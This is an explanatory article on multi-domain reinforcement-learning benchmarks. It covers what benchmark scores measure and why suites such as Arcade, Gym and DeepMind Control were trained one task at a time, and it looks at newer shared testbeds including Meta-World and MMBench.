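# Multi-domain reinforcement-learning benchmarks: from one agent per task to shared tests across many tasks and robot bodies

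## What a reinforcement-learning benchmark measures

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by trial and error. The program, called the agent, acts in a simulated or real world, and after each action it receives a number that indicates how well it is doing. Researchers have used it to train agents to play board and video games and to control robots.

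A reinforcement-learning benchmark is a published collection of such problems, with software and scoring rules, that researchers use to compare learning methods. For a long time, researchers usually trained a new agent from scratch on each problem. Newer benchmarks combine robot arms, walking bodies and arcade games, and researchers train one agent on all of them. Methods that do well in either setup are often called "general", but the two kinds of results support quite different conclusions.

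### One walker, step by step

One example is the simulated walker in *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018), a two-legged body that moves in a vertical plane. At each moment the agent receives an observation, which consists of 24 numbers about the body's position and motion. It responds with an action, six numbers between −1 and 1 that drive the body. The simulator then computes the physics for the next fraction of a second and returns a new observation and a single number, the reward. This exchange is called an environment step, and researchers usually state a training budget as a number of these steps.

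The reward defines what the agent should achieve. When the walker's job is to stand, the reward depends on an upright torso at some minimum height. When its job is to walk or run, the reward also has a part for forward speed. The same collection contains a second two-legged runner, the cheetah, whose reward depends on speed alone:

r = max(0, min(v/10, 1)), where v is the forward speed in metres per second.

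A body moving at 5 metres per second earns 0.5 on that step. At 10 metres per second or more it earns 1, and it earns nothing for standing still or moving backwards.

An episode is one attempt from a starting position to an end point, here lasting 1,000 steps. The return is the sum of the rewards in the episode. Because each reward in this collection's benchmark tasks lies between 0 and 1, each return lies between 0 and 1,000. A cheetah running at a steady 5 metres per second would get 500. Benchmark tables report returns, normally averaged over several episodes and several training runs. Each run has its own seed, the number that starts its random number generators, and different seeds can produce noticeably different agents.

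A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It takes in observations and outputs an action or a set of probabilities over actions. In most current agents the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to increase the return. Most algorithms also estimate a value function, which gives the return the agent can expect from a given situation if it keeps following its policy. Reward and value can differ sharply. For example, if two walkers are moving at the same speed but one is balanced and the other is toppling, they might earn similar rewards on this step, but the toppling one has a much lower value because it is about to lose its speed.

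Many algorithms maximise a discounted return, R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ and so on, in which later rewards count for less because the discount factor γ is a little below 1. With γ = 0.99, the hundredth reward counts for about 37% of the first. Tassa and colleagues trained their agents on discounted returns but reported the plain sum over 1,000 steps, so even in this simple case the reported score differs slightly from what the agents learned to maximise.

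A benchmark directly measures the return that specific trained policies achieve on specific problems after a given amount of training. Any claim about the algorithm that produced those policies is an inference from these returns, and how widely it applies depends on how the researchers trained the policies and what they changed between problems.

### Environments, tasks, bodies and domains

*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 2,000 publications, distinguishes between "environment" and "task", which people often use interchangeably. In its scheme, an environment consists of the possible states, the available actions and the rule for how one state follows another. A task adds a goal: a reward function, a set of starting states, a discount factor and a time limit. One environment can therefore have any number of tasks. Benchmark designers usually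 count each pair of an environment and a reward function, such as "walker, run", as one task.

*Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022) uses the walker for four tasks: stand, walk, run and flip. The tasks share the same body and physics and differ only in their reward. The flip reward, for example, encourages the body to spin.

The reward can also differ between two versions of what looks like the same task. The documentation of the Gym Library, another widely used collection, describes a similar walker that earns one point for each step on which it is still "alive", plus its forward speed, minus a penalty on its control signals. At 3 metres per second, this walker earns about 4 points per step before the penalty, while its counterpart in the DeepMind Control Suite earns at most 1. Their returns are therefore not comparable, even though both walkers are rewarded for moving forward.

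An embodiment is the body that an agent controls, with its own sensors, joints and actions. *TwinJEPA* (2026), a paper on goal-directed control, uses the word in this sense when it contrasts the cheetah with the walker. Both bodies take six action numbers, but the cheetah produces 17 observation numbers and the walker produces 24, so a network built for one cannot process the other's observations without some adaptation.

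The standard formal treatment of reinforcement learning counts a robot's body as part of the environment rather than the agent. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* places the motors, mechanical linkages and sensors in the environment because the agent cannot change them at will. A new body is therefore formally a new environment, even when the goal ("run forward") is the same.

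"Domain" is the least settled of these words. Tassa and colleagues use it for one physical model, so the walker and the cheetah are two domains. Hansen, Su and Wang (2025) use it more broadly in *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control*. Their benchmark, MMBench, sorts 200 tasks into 10 domains, with the walker and the cheetah in one domain and Atari games in another. "Multi-domain" has this broader sense, in which a domain is a group of tasks that share a simulator or game engine and a general style. A suite is a published set of tasks with common software and may contain one or several domains.

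### Where the experience comes from

Agents also differ in the data they learn from. In online reinforcement learning, the agent gathers its own data by acting during training. If it wrongly estimates that leaning forward earns a high reward, it will lean forward, fall over and revise the estimate. The agent can correct its mistakes this way, but it needs a simulator or robot that can run for a very large number of steps.

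Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed dataset of past behaviour and the rewards that followed. The agent cannot try anything new, so it cannot directly check its value estimates for actions missing from the dataset.

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy demonstrated actions and needs no rewards. According to Hansen and colleagues, most current attempts at general-purpose robot control use imitation learning on large collections of near-expert recordings, for example from people operating robots remotely. They note that these recordings are in limited supply and that the quality of the demonstrations limits the quality of the policy. Imitation learning can also be combined with reinforcement learning. Newt, the agent that accompanies MMBench, learns from demonstrations first and then continues learning online.

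Agents also differ in whether they use a predictor of what their actions will do to the world, often called a world model. A model-free agent adjusts its policy or value estimates directly from experience, without learning to make such predictions. A model-based agent has a world model from the start or learns one. Dreamer, the agent in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), improves its policy during training on sequences generated by its world model, then acts without looking ahead. Newt also uses its world model while acting, to compare possible sequences of actions before choosing one.

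### Four claims that all get called "general"

A researcher who reports good scores on a suite of 50 games could have used at least four different procedures, which differ in what the researcher shares across games. The researcher can share the weights and the hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training starts, such as the size of each learning step or the discount factor.

| Claim | What the researcher does with the 50 games | Agents at the end |
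|---|---|---|
| 1. Retuned algorithm | Finds the best settings for each game, then trains a new agent on each | 50 |
| 2. Fixed settings | Chooses one group of settings, then trains a new agent on each game | 50 |
| 3. Shared weights | Trains one agent on all 50 games together | 1 |
| 4. Transfer | Trains one agent on, say, 40 games and tests it on the other 10 | 1 |

**Retuned algorithm.** When an algorithm is retuned for each game, a good result shows that someone with enough time can get it to work on each one. It gives little idea of how the algorithm would do on a new game without the same effort. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect of this tuning. They ran four algorithms on six small control problems, with 250 runs for each combination. They first chose the best settings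 for each problem separately, then chose the settings with the best average score across all six. The ranking of the four algorithms did not change. But an agent based on a neural network did worse than random play on two of the six problems when it had to use the same settings for all of them, a weakness that separate tuning had hidden. Those settings still had the best average score in the search because they did well on the other four problems.

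**Fixed settings.** Using the same settings for every task supports a considerably stronger claim than tuning them for each one. Hafner and colleagues ran Dreamer on more than 150 tasks in eight domains with a single configuration, and it outperformed methods designed and tuned for individual benchmarks. One difficulty is that the sizes of rewards and returns vary widely between tasks. Dreamer handles this partly by compressing large numbers with a function called symlog, sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1), which turns 1 into about 0.7 and 1,000 into about 6.9. Only the algorithm and its settings carry over between tasks. Dreamer still trains a separate network for each task, so the network that learned to find diamonds in Minecraft is of no use in an Atari game.

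The Arcade Learning Environment, the best-known suite of Atari games, is an early example of the same idea. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, tuned their methods on five "training games" and reported results on 50 "testing games". These terms can mislead a modern reader, because the agents trained on the testing games before being evaluated on them. Each method trained on each testing game for 5,000 episodes, then played 500 more with learning switched off. The testing games were held out only when the researchers chose the methods' settings. The researchers repeated the procedure 30 times per game, so each method produced 1,500 separately trained agents on the testing games, each trained and evaluated on a single game.

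This is still a useful test. One method, which tries to detect objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the five tuning games and much worse on the rest.

In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) wrote of training a separate agent for each task that "the learning algorithm is general, but each solution is not". They instead trained a single network on 57 Atari games at once. The network received no label identifying the game and had to work that out from the screen. Its median score was 110%, against about 60% for the strongest earlier agent of this kind, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%. The median would have been the same if the network had scored far lower on its 28 weakest games.

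When one network is trained on many games, they must share its limited capacity, a problem that separate agents don't have. Games with large or frequent rewards cause larger changes to the weights, so learning can drift towards them and away from the others. When training on some tasks worsens performance on others, the effect is called interference. Hessel and colleagues countered it by rescaling each game's returns so that all the games had a similar influence on learning.

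Each claim in the table does not necessarily include the ones above it. An agent with shared weights can still depend on careful tuning. The PopArt experiments included an automatic search for good hyperparameters, and Newt uses a separate discount factor for each task because episode lengths vary widely. Such results show that one network can learn many skills, but they don't establish whether the same recipe would work on a different suite without retuning.

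**Transfer** tests are the only ones in which the agent meets something absent from its training. This may be a new task for a familiar body, as when a walker that has learned to stand and run must now flip, or a new body. What the agent has learned about the physics of its body still applies to a new task, but much of it may not apply to a new body.

The amount of extra training also matters. A zero-shot test allows none, and a few-shot test allows a little. Hansen and colleagues keep 20 tasks separate from the 200 in MMBench and report that Newt adapts quickly to unseen tasks and bodies with further online training. This is few-shot evidence, because the weights being scored are not exactly those from the original training.

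A score labelled "test" does not by itself establish transfer. Hessel and colleagues also trained an agent on 30 three-dimensional levels and reported 73.5% on the training levels and 72.8% on the test levels. Only two of the 30 levels had separate test versions, so the similar scores are not strong evidence of transfer.

The size of a suite does not determine which of these claims a result supports. A suite of hundreds of tasks can still be used only for single-task training, in which a separate agent, called a specialist, is trained on each task. Most work on the Atari games used them this way before Hessel and colleagues trained one generalist on all 57. MMBench has been used both ways. Hansen and colleagues trained 200 specialists, one per task, to record the demonstrations, and then trained Newt on all 200 tasks at once.

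## Why Arcade, Gym and DeepMind Control were used one task at a time

Researchers released four influential task suites between 2012 and 2018. The designers hoped to encourage general methods, but most users trained a new agent for each task. The original papers and later reviews of the suites' use help explain why.

| Suite | Tasks | What the agent observes | Actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
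| Arcade Learning Environment (2012) | 55 games in the first experiments | A screen of 160 × 210 pixels, or the console's memory | 18 joystick and button combinations | Points in the game |
| rllab (2016) | 31 | Lists of numbers, such as joint angles and speeds | Continuous, such as forces on joints | Average return over the whole of training |
| OpenAI Gym (2016) | No fixed number; its successor has 22 built in | Differs by task | Differs by task | Return, and how quickly the agent reaches it |
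| DeepMind Control Suite (2018) | 28 in the benchmark set | 3 to 67 numbers, or camera images | 1 to 21 numbers | 0 to 1,000 |

### What the designers intended

The Arcade Learning Environment runs games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. Its emulator, a program that imitates the console's hardware, runs at up to 6,000 frames per second, 100 times normal speed. The reward is usually the change in the player's score since the last step. Bellemare and colleagues wanted tasks that were varied, interesting and made by an independent party. Atari's programmers wrote their games for people, so they had no reason to favour anyone's learning algorithm.

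Atari games did not, however, test control of robots whose joints can each take any setting in a range. Many algorithms for these games estimate a value for every possible action and pick the action with the highest value, which is easy with 18 actions but much harder for such a robot. Even if a body with 21 joints had only three settings per joint, it would have more than 10 billion possible actions.

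*Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2016) introduced rllab to fill this gap. Five of its tasks are classic problems such as balancing a pole on a cart, and seven involve making a simulated body move forward. Another 15 are harder versions of the classic problems, in which the agent lacks speed readings, must handle noise and delays, or faces physics that change between episodes. The last four combine movement with a larger goal, such as getting through a maze. None of the algorithms tested scored above zero on these four.

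They reported results for one algorithm on one task at a time. For most algorithms, they searched for good settings on two tasks in each category. They then tried both winning settings on the category's other tasks and reported the better result. This procedure falls between retuning an algorithm for every task and fixing its settings in advance.

Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016), in *OpenAI Gym*, brought Atari games, board games, small text problems and simulated robots together under one programming interface. Their website had a separate scoreboard for each environment, Gym's word for a task. They asked users to publish their code and a description of their method, and to pay attention to how quickly an agent learned, since anyone with enough computing power can push up the final score. They wrote, "Right now, the tasks are meant to be solved from scratch," and planned to later add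 sequences of tasks for studying transfer.

Gym's maintained successor is Gymnasium (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024). Its 22 built-in environments include 11 robot tasks that use MuJoCo, a physics simulator, while Atari games now come from a compatible package. Gymnasium also distinguishes between two ways an episode can end, which Gym did not clearly separate, so a learning algorithm could easily confuse them. If a walker falls over and the task ends there, the agent should expect no further reward, but if the time limit runs out while the walker is still running, the agent should value its position as if it could have carried on.

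Scores in rllab and Gym were hard to combine. TRPO, one of the better algorithms in the rllab experiments, averaged about 4,870 on balancing a pole, 96 on swimming and −62 on driving a car up a hill, all good results for those tasks. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021) notes that a humanoid task behaved differently in the two libraries, and says the DeepMind Control Suite was created partly because rllab's scores were not comparable.

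Every benchmark task in the Control Suite has the same maximum score of 1,000, so Tassa and colleagues could average an algorithm's scores over the whole suite. They took this average as an indication of the algorithm's generality, although it combined the scores of separately trained agents. Each algorithm kept the same settings across all tasks.

DeepMind Control Suite also selected tasks in a way that suited agents trained on a single task. Its designers ran several learning agents on each draft task and revised it until the physics was stable and at least one agent could solve it. Tasks that no agent solved went into a separate set. The benchmark set therefore contains only tasks that an agent can learn without experience on other tasks.

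The DeepMind Control suite is still widely used. *V-Simba* (2026), a paper on learning control from images, calls it a standard benchmark but leaves out its easiest tasks. The suite has grown since 2018, and its most complex body now has a 223-dimensional state and a 38-dimensional action space.

### Later work and the split between tuning and testing games

Bellemare and colleagues tuned on five games and tested on 50 others, to guard against methods that work only on familiar games. They drew the 50 at random from 123 suitable games, and said researchers should ideally run the final test only once and not change the algorithm afterwards.

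Later researchers did not follow this rule consistently. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) reported that some had chosen their settings using all the games, while others had tuned separately for each game. An average score over 60 games could therefore come from a fixed algorithm in one paper and from an algorithm retuned for each game in another.

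The review found several other differences that made scores hard to compare:

- **When an episode ends.** Some researchers ended a training episode when the player lost a life, and others only when the game was over. Losing a life is useful information for an agent, but it also requires the researcher to supply something specific to the game.
- **How much training an agent gets.** The first Arcade experiments gave every agent the same number of episodes. In many games a better player survives longer, so an agent that learned early also received more data. Later work usually counted frames instead.
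- **Which score to report.** Some papers reported the best policy found at any point in training. In the game Centipede, one algorithm reached a high score early and then lost most of it, and a table of best scores would hide this.

Machado and colleagues recommended going back to tuning agents on a separate set of games, ending episodes only when the game is over, and reporting the average score of the last 100 training episodes at several fixed points. They followed this advice in their own experiments, but papers continued to use different settings. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, found that two popular software libraries still end an episode by default when the agent loses a life, while two others do not. Two researchers who both use the default settings may therefore be testing their agents on different problems. Castro's experiments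 show that this setting can have a large effect on scores.

### Memorised games and sticky actions

The review also dealt with a flaw in the Arcade Learning Environment. Neither the original console nor the emulator had a source of randomness, so every game started in the same state and the same sequence of actions always produced the same result. An agent could therefore get a high score by finding one good sequence and repeating it, without looking at the screen.

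Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with an algorithm called the Brute. It stores in a tree every sequence of actions it has tried, along with the rewards that followed. It replays the best sequence so far, occasionally inserting a random action to look for an improvement. In an earlier evaluation, this crude method had beaten the best learning algorithm at the time on 45 of 55 games.

Their remedy was "sticky actions". At each frame, there is a 25% chance that the emulator ignores the agent's new choice and repeats the previous action:

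executed action = the new choice with probability 0.75, or the previous action with probability 0.25.

A memorised sequence soon goes wrong under this rule. If each of 100 consecutive actions differs from the one before, the chance that they all take effect on time is 0.75¹⁰⁰, or less than one in a trillion. An agent that watches the screen can respond to the delay. Most Atari agents also hold each choice for four frames, and the chance that a choice has no effect in any of the four is only 1 in 256.

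The table compares the Brute with DQN, a 2015 agent that uses a neural network to learn from the screen. Each number is an average score after 50 million frames of training.

| Game | Brute, no randomness | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no randomness | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
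| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute beat DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders when the games had no randomness. Sticky actions cut the Brute's score by about 96% on Asterix and 90% on Space Invaders, but barely changed DQN's scores. A third algorithm, which used hand-designed descriptions of the screen, lost just under a fifth of its score on these two games. Sticky actions may therefore make some games slightly harder even for agents that don't memorise.

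Earlier remedies were weaker. Some researchers started each episode with a random number of frames in which the agent did nothing. This has no effect in Freeway, and the game is still fully predictable after those frames, so methods like the Brute still do well. Gym held each action for a random number of frames, but the agent could not react to anything that happened during those frames.

Sticky actions test whether an agent can cope with small surprises in a game it has trained on. They don't test how it plays other games, so an agent that passes may still be able to play only that one.

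### Testing the explanations

Machado and colleagues observed that most work with the Arcade games used a separately trained agent for each game. Researchers could have had several reasons, and comparing the suites helps to test them because each suite lacks some obstacles to joint training but has others.

Differences in observations and actions between tasks are an obvious obstacle to training one agent across Gym or the Control Suite. The Control Suite's pendulum has three observation values and one action value, while its humanoid has 67 and 21. Gymnasium's tools for running many simulations at once are also built for batches of identical environments, so they suit training on one task better than training on many.

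But this can't be the main explanation for Atari, where every game has the same screen size and can accept the same 18 actions. Most software libraries now remove each game's redundant actions by default, which creates a mismatch between games. Castro gives the example of Phoenix, which keeps only 8 of the 18. Researchers can turn this option off, though, and Bellemare and colleagues did not use it in their experiments. The Control Suite's walker is similar evidence, since Tassa and colleagues trained a separate agent for each of its three tasks even though all three use the same body.

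**Reward scales** differed between tasks in Atari and rllab, which made joint training harder because tasks with large rewards can dominate a shared network. They were also a problem in separate training when researchers wanted to use the same settings for every task. DQN therefore clipped all rewards to between −1 and 1, so the agent could not distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000. A common scale was not enough to end separate training, since DeepMind put all the Control Suite's benchmark rewards on one scale from the beginning and still trained a separate agent for each task.

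Interference between tasks better explains why researchers kept training on one task at a time than why they started. Brockman and colleagues did not mention it when they wrote that agents should learn Gym's tasks from scratch. By 2017, attempts to transfer skills between Atari games had covered only about a dozen fairly similar games, and they generally needed an expert network for a game first. Machado and colleagues also warned that transfer can do harm when two games are too different. Researchers who knew of these results had a good reason to avoid joint training, but there was still little evidence about how serious interference would be across a full suite.

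Compute influenced this choice less directly than one might expect, because training a separate agent for each task takes a lot of it. For their DQN results, Machado and colleagues trained five agents on each of 60 games. Each agent played 200 million frames, or about 38 days at normal speed, so the 300 agents together played for more than 31 years. The Control Suite's published results for agents that learned from body measurements required 980 separate training runs.

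Separate runs are practical for a small laboratory, which can spread them over time, repeat one that failed or test only a few games. Testing only a few games is risky, however, because the choice of games can dramatically change how agents rank, as Castro found when comparing DQN with a later agent called Rainbow. The sources connect the resources needed for experiments more directly to two other habits. Brockman and colleagues considered running everyone's code on unseen environments too resource-intensive, which discouraged transfer tests. Machado and colleagues observed that the resources needed to rerun old algorithms were one reason researchers copied scores from earlier papers, even when the procedures differed.

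**Comparability with published scores** is a better-supported reason. When many papers report scores game by game, a new agent trained in the same way can be compared with all of them, whereas an agent trained on all the games together has few published results to be compared with. Researchers also settled on 200 million frames of training largely to match the original DQN results, even though the second 100 million frames brought little measurable improvement in many games. When Machado and colleagues tested DQN at 100 million and 200 million frames, the longer training produced a statistically significant improvement in only 18 of 60 games, though with five runs per game they could have missed smaller improvements.

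The same concern probably affected the choice of suites. For a 2026 survey, Luo and colleagues evaluated 2,183 papers and selected more than 200 environments for closer study. They write that researchers often choose environments because they are popular rather than because they suit the question. But procedures differed so much that many of the resulting comparisons were less reliable than they looked.

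The best scientific reason to train on each task separately is that it **isolates the effect of one change to an algorithm**. Suppose a researcher changes how an agent explores, and its score in one game falls. If the agent trained only on that game, the new exploration method is a likely cause. If it trained on 57 games, the score might also have fallen because the change helped the agent in another game, which then took up more of the network's capacity, and the researcher would have to separate the two effects.

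Separate training removes only this one source of confusion. Castro describes how a new method called SimPLe appeared to beat Rainbow on a test with very little training data, until other researchers tuned Rainbow properly and found it considerably stronger. In another case, DQN improved significantly when researchers replaced only its optimiser, the routine that updates the network's weights. Even though both comparisons used separately trained agents, researchers could still mistake a difference in tuning or implementation for a better algorithm.

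The explanation that best fits the evidence is that researchers wanted to compare results and isolate changes, because this applies to all four suites. Incompatible bodies explain much of the one-task-at-a-time practice in robot control, but very little of it in Atari. The evidence is circumstantial because it comes mainly from how researchers built and used the suites. Individual researchers may have had other reasons.

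### Dreamer and the case for separate training

Training a new agent from scratch on each of many different tasks, without retuning the algorithm, is a reasonable way to test whether the algorithm learns reliably. Someone with a new problem, such as controlling a particular machine, often needs an algorithm that will learn it without months of adjustment, and an agent that already plays 57 Atari games may be of no use to them.

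The third version of Dreamer is the most convincing example. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) published it in *Nature* as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, two years after their first report. They used the same settings everywhere and trained each agent on a single graphics processor. The benchmarks differed greatly in what the agent could observe and how much experience it received:

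| Benchmark | Tasks | Training per task | Dreamer's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 57 | 200 million frames | Better than MuZero, a strong planning agent |
| ProcGen (games with random levels) | 16 | 50 million frames | Equal to the best tuned specialist method |
| DMLab (three-dimensional worlds) | 30 | 100 million frames | Better than earlier agents with about ten times the data |
| Atari with little data | 26 | 400,000 frames | Behind EfficientZero, better than the other methods |
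| Control from body measurements | 18 | 500,000 steps | Best published result |
| Control from images | 20 | 1 million steps | Best published result |
| BSuite (small diagnostic problems) | 23 | Varies | Best published result |
| Minecraft diamonds | 1 | 100 million steps | First success without human data or a staged series of easier tasks |

Dreamer only matched the best method on ProcGen, and EfficientZero kept the record on Atari with little data. EfficientZero also restarted levels early, though, which makes the comparison difficult. But developers had often tuned the competing methods for a single benchmark. Hafner and colleagues also ran PPO, a widely used and robust algorithm, with one configuration chosen to work well across all the domains, and Dreamer did substantially better.

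Minecraft provides the best evidence that the settings carry over to new problems. To get a diamond, an agent has to find 12 items in sequence in a new, randomly generated world, with very few rewards. One run took about nine days, so extensive tuning would have been difficult, and Hafner and colleagues used their default settings. Every agent they trained found diamonds. However, they made blocks easier to break, as earlier work had done, because an agent that chooses its actions partly at random struggles to hold down a key for long enough.

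Separate training also helped explain why Dreamer worked. Hafner and colleagues removed its components one at a time and retrained it on each of 14 tasks. Each component meant to make learning more robust was critical on some tasks and had little effect on others. If one network had been shared across all 14 tasks, a failure on one could have changed the results on the rest, making this pattern harder to see.

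These results are strong evidence for a general learning algorithm. Keyon Vafa, a Harvard computer scientist who was not one of the developers, was quoted in Scientific American (2025) describing the work as "training a single algorithm to perform well across diverse reinforcement-learning tasks". But every agent is trained from scratch, so the number of training runs grows with the number of tasks, even when tasks share the same body and physics. Hafner and colleagues listed a single world model shared across domains as a direction for future work.

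Researchers had already begun to build suites for studying this kind of sharing. *dm_control* (2020), which describes a later version of DeepMind's control software, lists several built to meet demand for research on transfer between tasks. One was Meta-World, a set of 50 robot-arm tasks that later became one of MMBench's ten domains.

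## Choosing the tasks, domains and bodies

Building a shared testbed starts with choosing how much its tasks and robot bodies should have in common. An agent can reuse much of what it learns if every task uses the same robot arm, but its score then provides no evidence about other bodies. Tasks with little in common test the agent more broadly, though it may gain nothing from training on them together. Designers have made this choice in very different ways since 2016.

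### From a thousand programs to a single desk

OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) was the broadest of the early collections. It was a platform for training one agent on games, websites and other computer programs. The agent saw the pixels on a screen and used a virtual keyboard and mouse. OpenAI packaged each program in a Docker container, a bundle of software that runs the same way on different machines, and connected it to Gym's programming interface. This did not require access to the program's source code, so the first release could include more than 1,000 environments.

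According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's OpenAI unveils new virtual playground to train computers*, the environments in Universe included Flash games, browser tasks and Grand Theft Auto V, and OpenAI's goal was "a single AI agent that can flexibly apply its past experience" to unfamiliar environments. MIT Technology Review mentioned office work, such as filling in forms and updating spreadsheets, as a possible use. In *Import AI*, Clark (2016), who worked at OpenAI, took its investment in Universe as a sign that environments and computing power were becoming strategically more important than fixed datasets.

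Universe did not become a standard benchmark, and OpenAI later deprecated it and directed users to Retro, a library of console games. Its speed may have contributed, because its programs ran in real time and agents gathered experience much more slowly than in the Atari emulator. The lack of a built-in reward in most computer programs may also have contributed. Atari games keep score, but for a task such as updating a spreadsheet, someone has to define a correct result and write software to check for it.

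DeepMind chose a much narrower range for DMLab-30 in 2018, with 30 levels in DeepMind Lab, a first-person simulator that uses the engine of the game Quake III Arena. The agent has the same kind of camera and the same controls in every level, but its goals range from exploring mazes and collecting objects to following written instructions and playing laser tag. DeepMind released the levels together with IMPALA, an agent built to train on all of them at once. Because the levels share one simulator, they are much easier to run together than a thousand unrelated programs, and skills such as moving through a doorway are useful in many of them. But DMLab-30 can't test whether an agent copes with a different body, because the controls never change.

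Yu, Quillen and colleagues applied the same idea to robotics in 2019 with Meta-World. Its 50 tasks all use a simulated Sawyer robot arm at a table, and include opening a drawer, pulling a lever and sliding a puck into a goal. Hansen and colleagues describe every task as having the same 39 observation values and four action values, which move the gripper and open or close it. Each task also has a detailed reward for training and a separate rule for judging whether the agent succeeded.

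Meta-World's designers specified how researchers should use the tasks, which earlier suites had mostly left open. Three of their settings are:

| Setting | The agent trains on | The researcher tests it on |
|---|---|---|
| MT10 | 10 tasks | The same 10 tasks |
| MT50 | 50 tasks | The same 50 tasks |
| ML45 | 45 tasks | The other 5 tasks, after a little practice on each |

MT10 and MT50 test whether an agent can learn many skills with one set of weights, while ML45 tests transfer. Yu and colleagues found that existing algorithms learned individual tasks reasonably well but struggled with as few as ten at once. All the tasks share a body, a table and a physics simulator, so mismatched observations or actions could not have caused this difficulty.

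RoboDesk (2021) is narrower still. Its nine tasks, such as pushing a green button or opening a drawer, all take place at the same simulated desk. The agent observes the positions and speeds of the robot and every object. These observations look the same for every task, so the agent also needs a label or an instruction to know what to do. In Atari, by contrast, the agent can usually tell from the screen which game it is playing.

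### What MMBench contains

Most later multitask work stayed within one or two families of tasks. TD-MPC2, the predecessor of Newt, learned 80 tasks from recorded data, and they came from only two sources, the DeepMind Control Suite and Meta-World. Hansen and colleagues put both of these into MMBench and added eight more domains:

| Domain | What it contains | Training tasks | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
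| Meta-World | One robot arm at a table | 49 | 490 |
| ManiSkill3 | Several robot arms, a four-legged robot and simpler bodies | 36 | 720 |
| Atari | Console games | 27 | 1,080 |
| DMControl | Simple bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite | 21 | 420 |
| MiniArcade | New two-dimensional games | 19 | 190 |
| DMControl Extended | Tasks such as running backward, plus some new bodies | 16 | 320 |
| OGBench | A moving point and a four-legged "ant", mostly finding their way to goals | 12 | 240 |
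| Box2D | A cartoon-like walker and a lunar lander | 8 | 320 |
| MuJoCo | Bodies from Gym, such as the half-cheetah | 6 | 120 |
| RoboDesk | One robot arm at a desk | 6 | 120 |
| **Total** | | **200** | **4,020** |

Of the 200 training tasks, 159 come from earlier work and 41 are new. The new ones are the 19 MiniArcade tasks and 22 additions to the existing domains. Another 20 tasks, from several domains, are only for testing how well a trained agent adapts.

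The single-task specialists produced 10 to 40 demonstrations for each task, depending on its difficulty. Hansen and colleagues discarded failures and, where a task had no clear rule for success, episodes with a return more than 25% below the typical value. The demonstrations make the benchmark usable with less training, because an agent that starts with successful examples needs less random exploration. They also change what the benchmark measures, because a method that uses them starts with information that a method learning from scratch lacks. Researchers therefore need to state which kind of method they are testing.

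### How the mix of tasks affects the score

Almost a quarter of MMBench's tasks come from Meta-World, and more than half come from the three largest domains. The overall score is an average over tasks, so Meta-World affects it about eight times as much as MuJoCo does. An improvement of 0.2 on every Meta-World task raises the overall score by about 0.05, compared with 0.006 for the same improvement on every MuJoCo task.

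Newt's overall score depends partly on which domains the benchmark includes and how it weights them. Averaged over all tasks, the score after 100 million steps is 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. It would be about 0.38 if each of the ten domains counted equally, and the task average would be about 0.48 without Atari, the agent's weakest domain.

Giving every domain the same weight isn't clearly better. Each of RoboDesk's six tasks would then count about eight times as much as a Meta-World task, even though both domains consist of moving objects with a robot arm. The boundaries between domains are also partly a matter of convention. MMBench treats DMControl and DMControl Extended as separate domains, although they share much of their software and some of their bodies. Reporting each domain's score alongside the average, as Hansen and colleagues do, lets readers see where an improvement came from.

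The number of tasks also depends on what the designers count as one task. In OGBench, Hansen and colleagues treat different goal positions in the same maze as a single task. Counting each position separately could have given the domain many times more tasks without giving the agent anything more to learn.

Diverse tasks can also be a problem, because learning one may be of little help with another. Newt did poorly on Atari, MuJoCo and Box2D, where it often scored about the same as a simpler agent that only copied the demonstrations. Hansen and colleagues suggest this is because tasks in these domains are relatively unique. Many Atari games, for instance, have little in common beyond their controls.

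This explanation is plausible, but there are at least two others for Atari. Hansen and colleagues gave the agent the console's 128 bytes of memory rather than the screen. Two games that look similar on the screen can store the player's position in different bytes, and Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what an agent can carry over from one game to another. The games are also hard for agents trained on each one separately, which scored lower on Atari than on any other domain. Replacing the memory with images could help separate these causes.

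The amount of structure that tasks share can therefore determine whether joint training appears to help. A researcher could favor joint training by choosing 50 tasks for one robot arm, or make it look worse by choosing 50 unrelated games. MMBench includes both kinds of task, so its results by domain are more useful than its average for judging when joint training works.

### Old tasks, new tasks and the cost of running them

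Reusing known tasks saves a lot of work, and researchers already have some idea of how difficult they are. But Hansen and colleagues had to change many of them to fit into one collection. They removed the rules that end episodes early in MuJoCo and Box2D, and cut Atari episodes to 1,000 steps because a good player can survive for more than 100,000 in a game such as Assault. They wrote new rewards for some OGBench tasks, since its designers had intended it for learning from recorded data. They also left out one Meta-World task because its simulation was faulty.

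A score on MMBench's version of a task therefore often can't be compared with published scores on the original. This removes one of the main reasons for using familiar tasks, although scores within MMBench can still be compared with each other.

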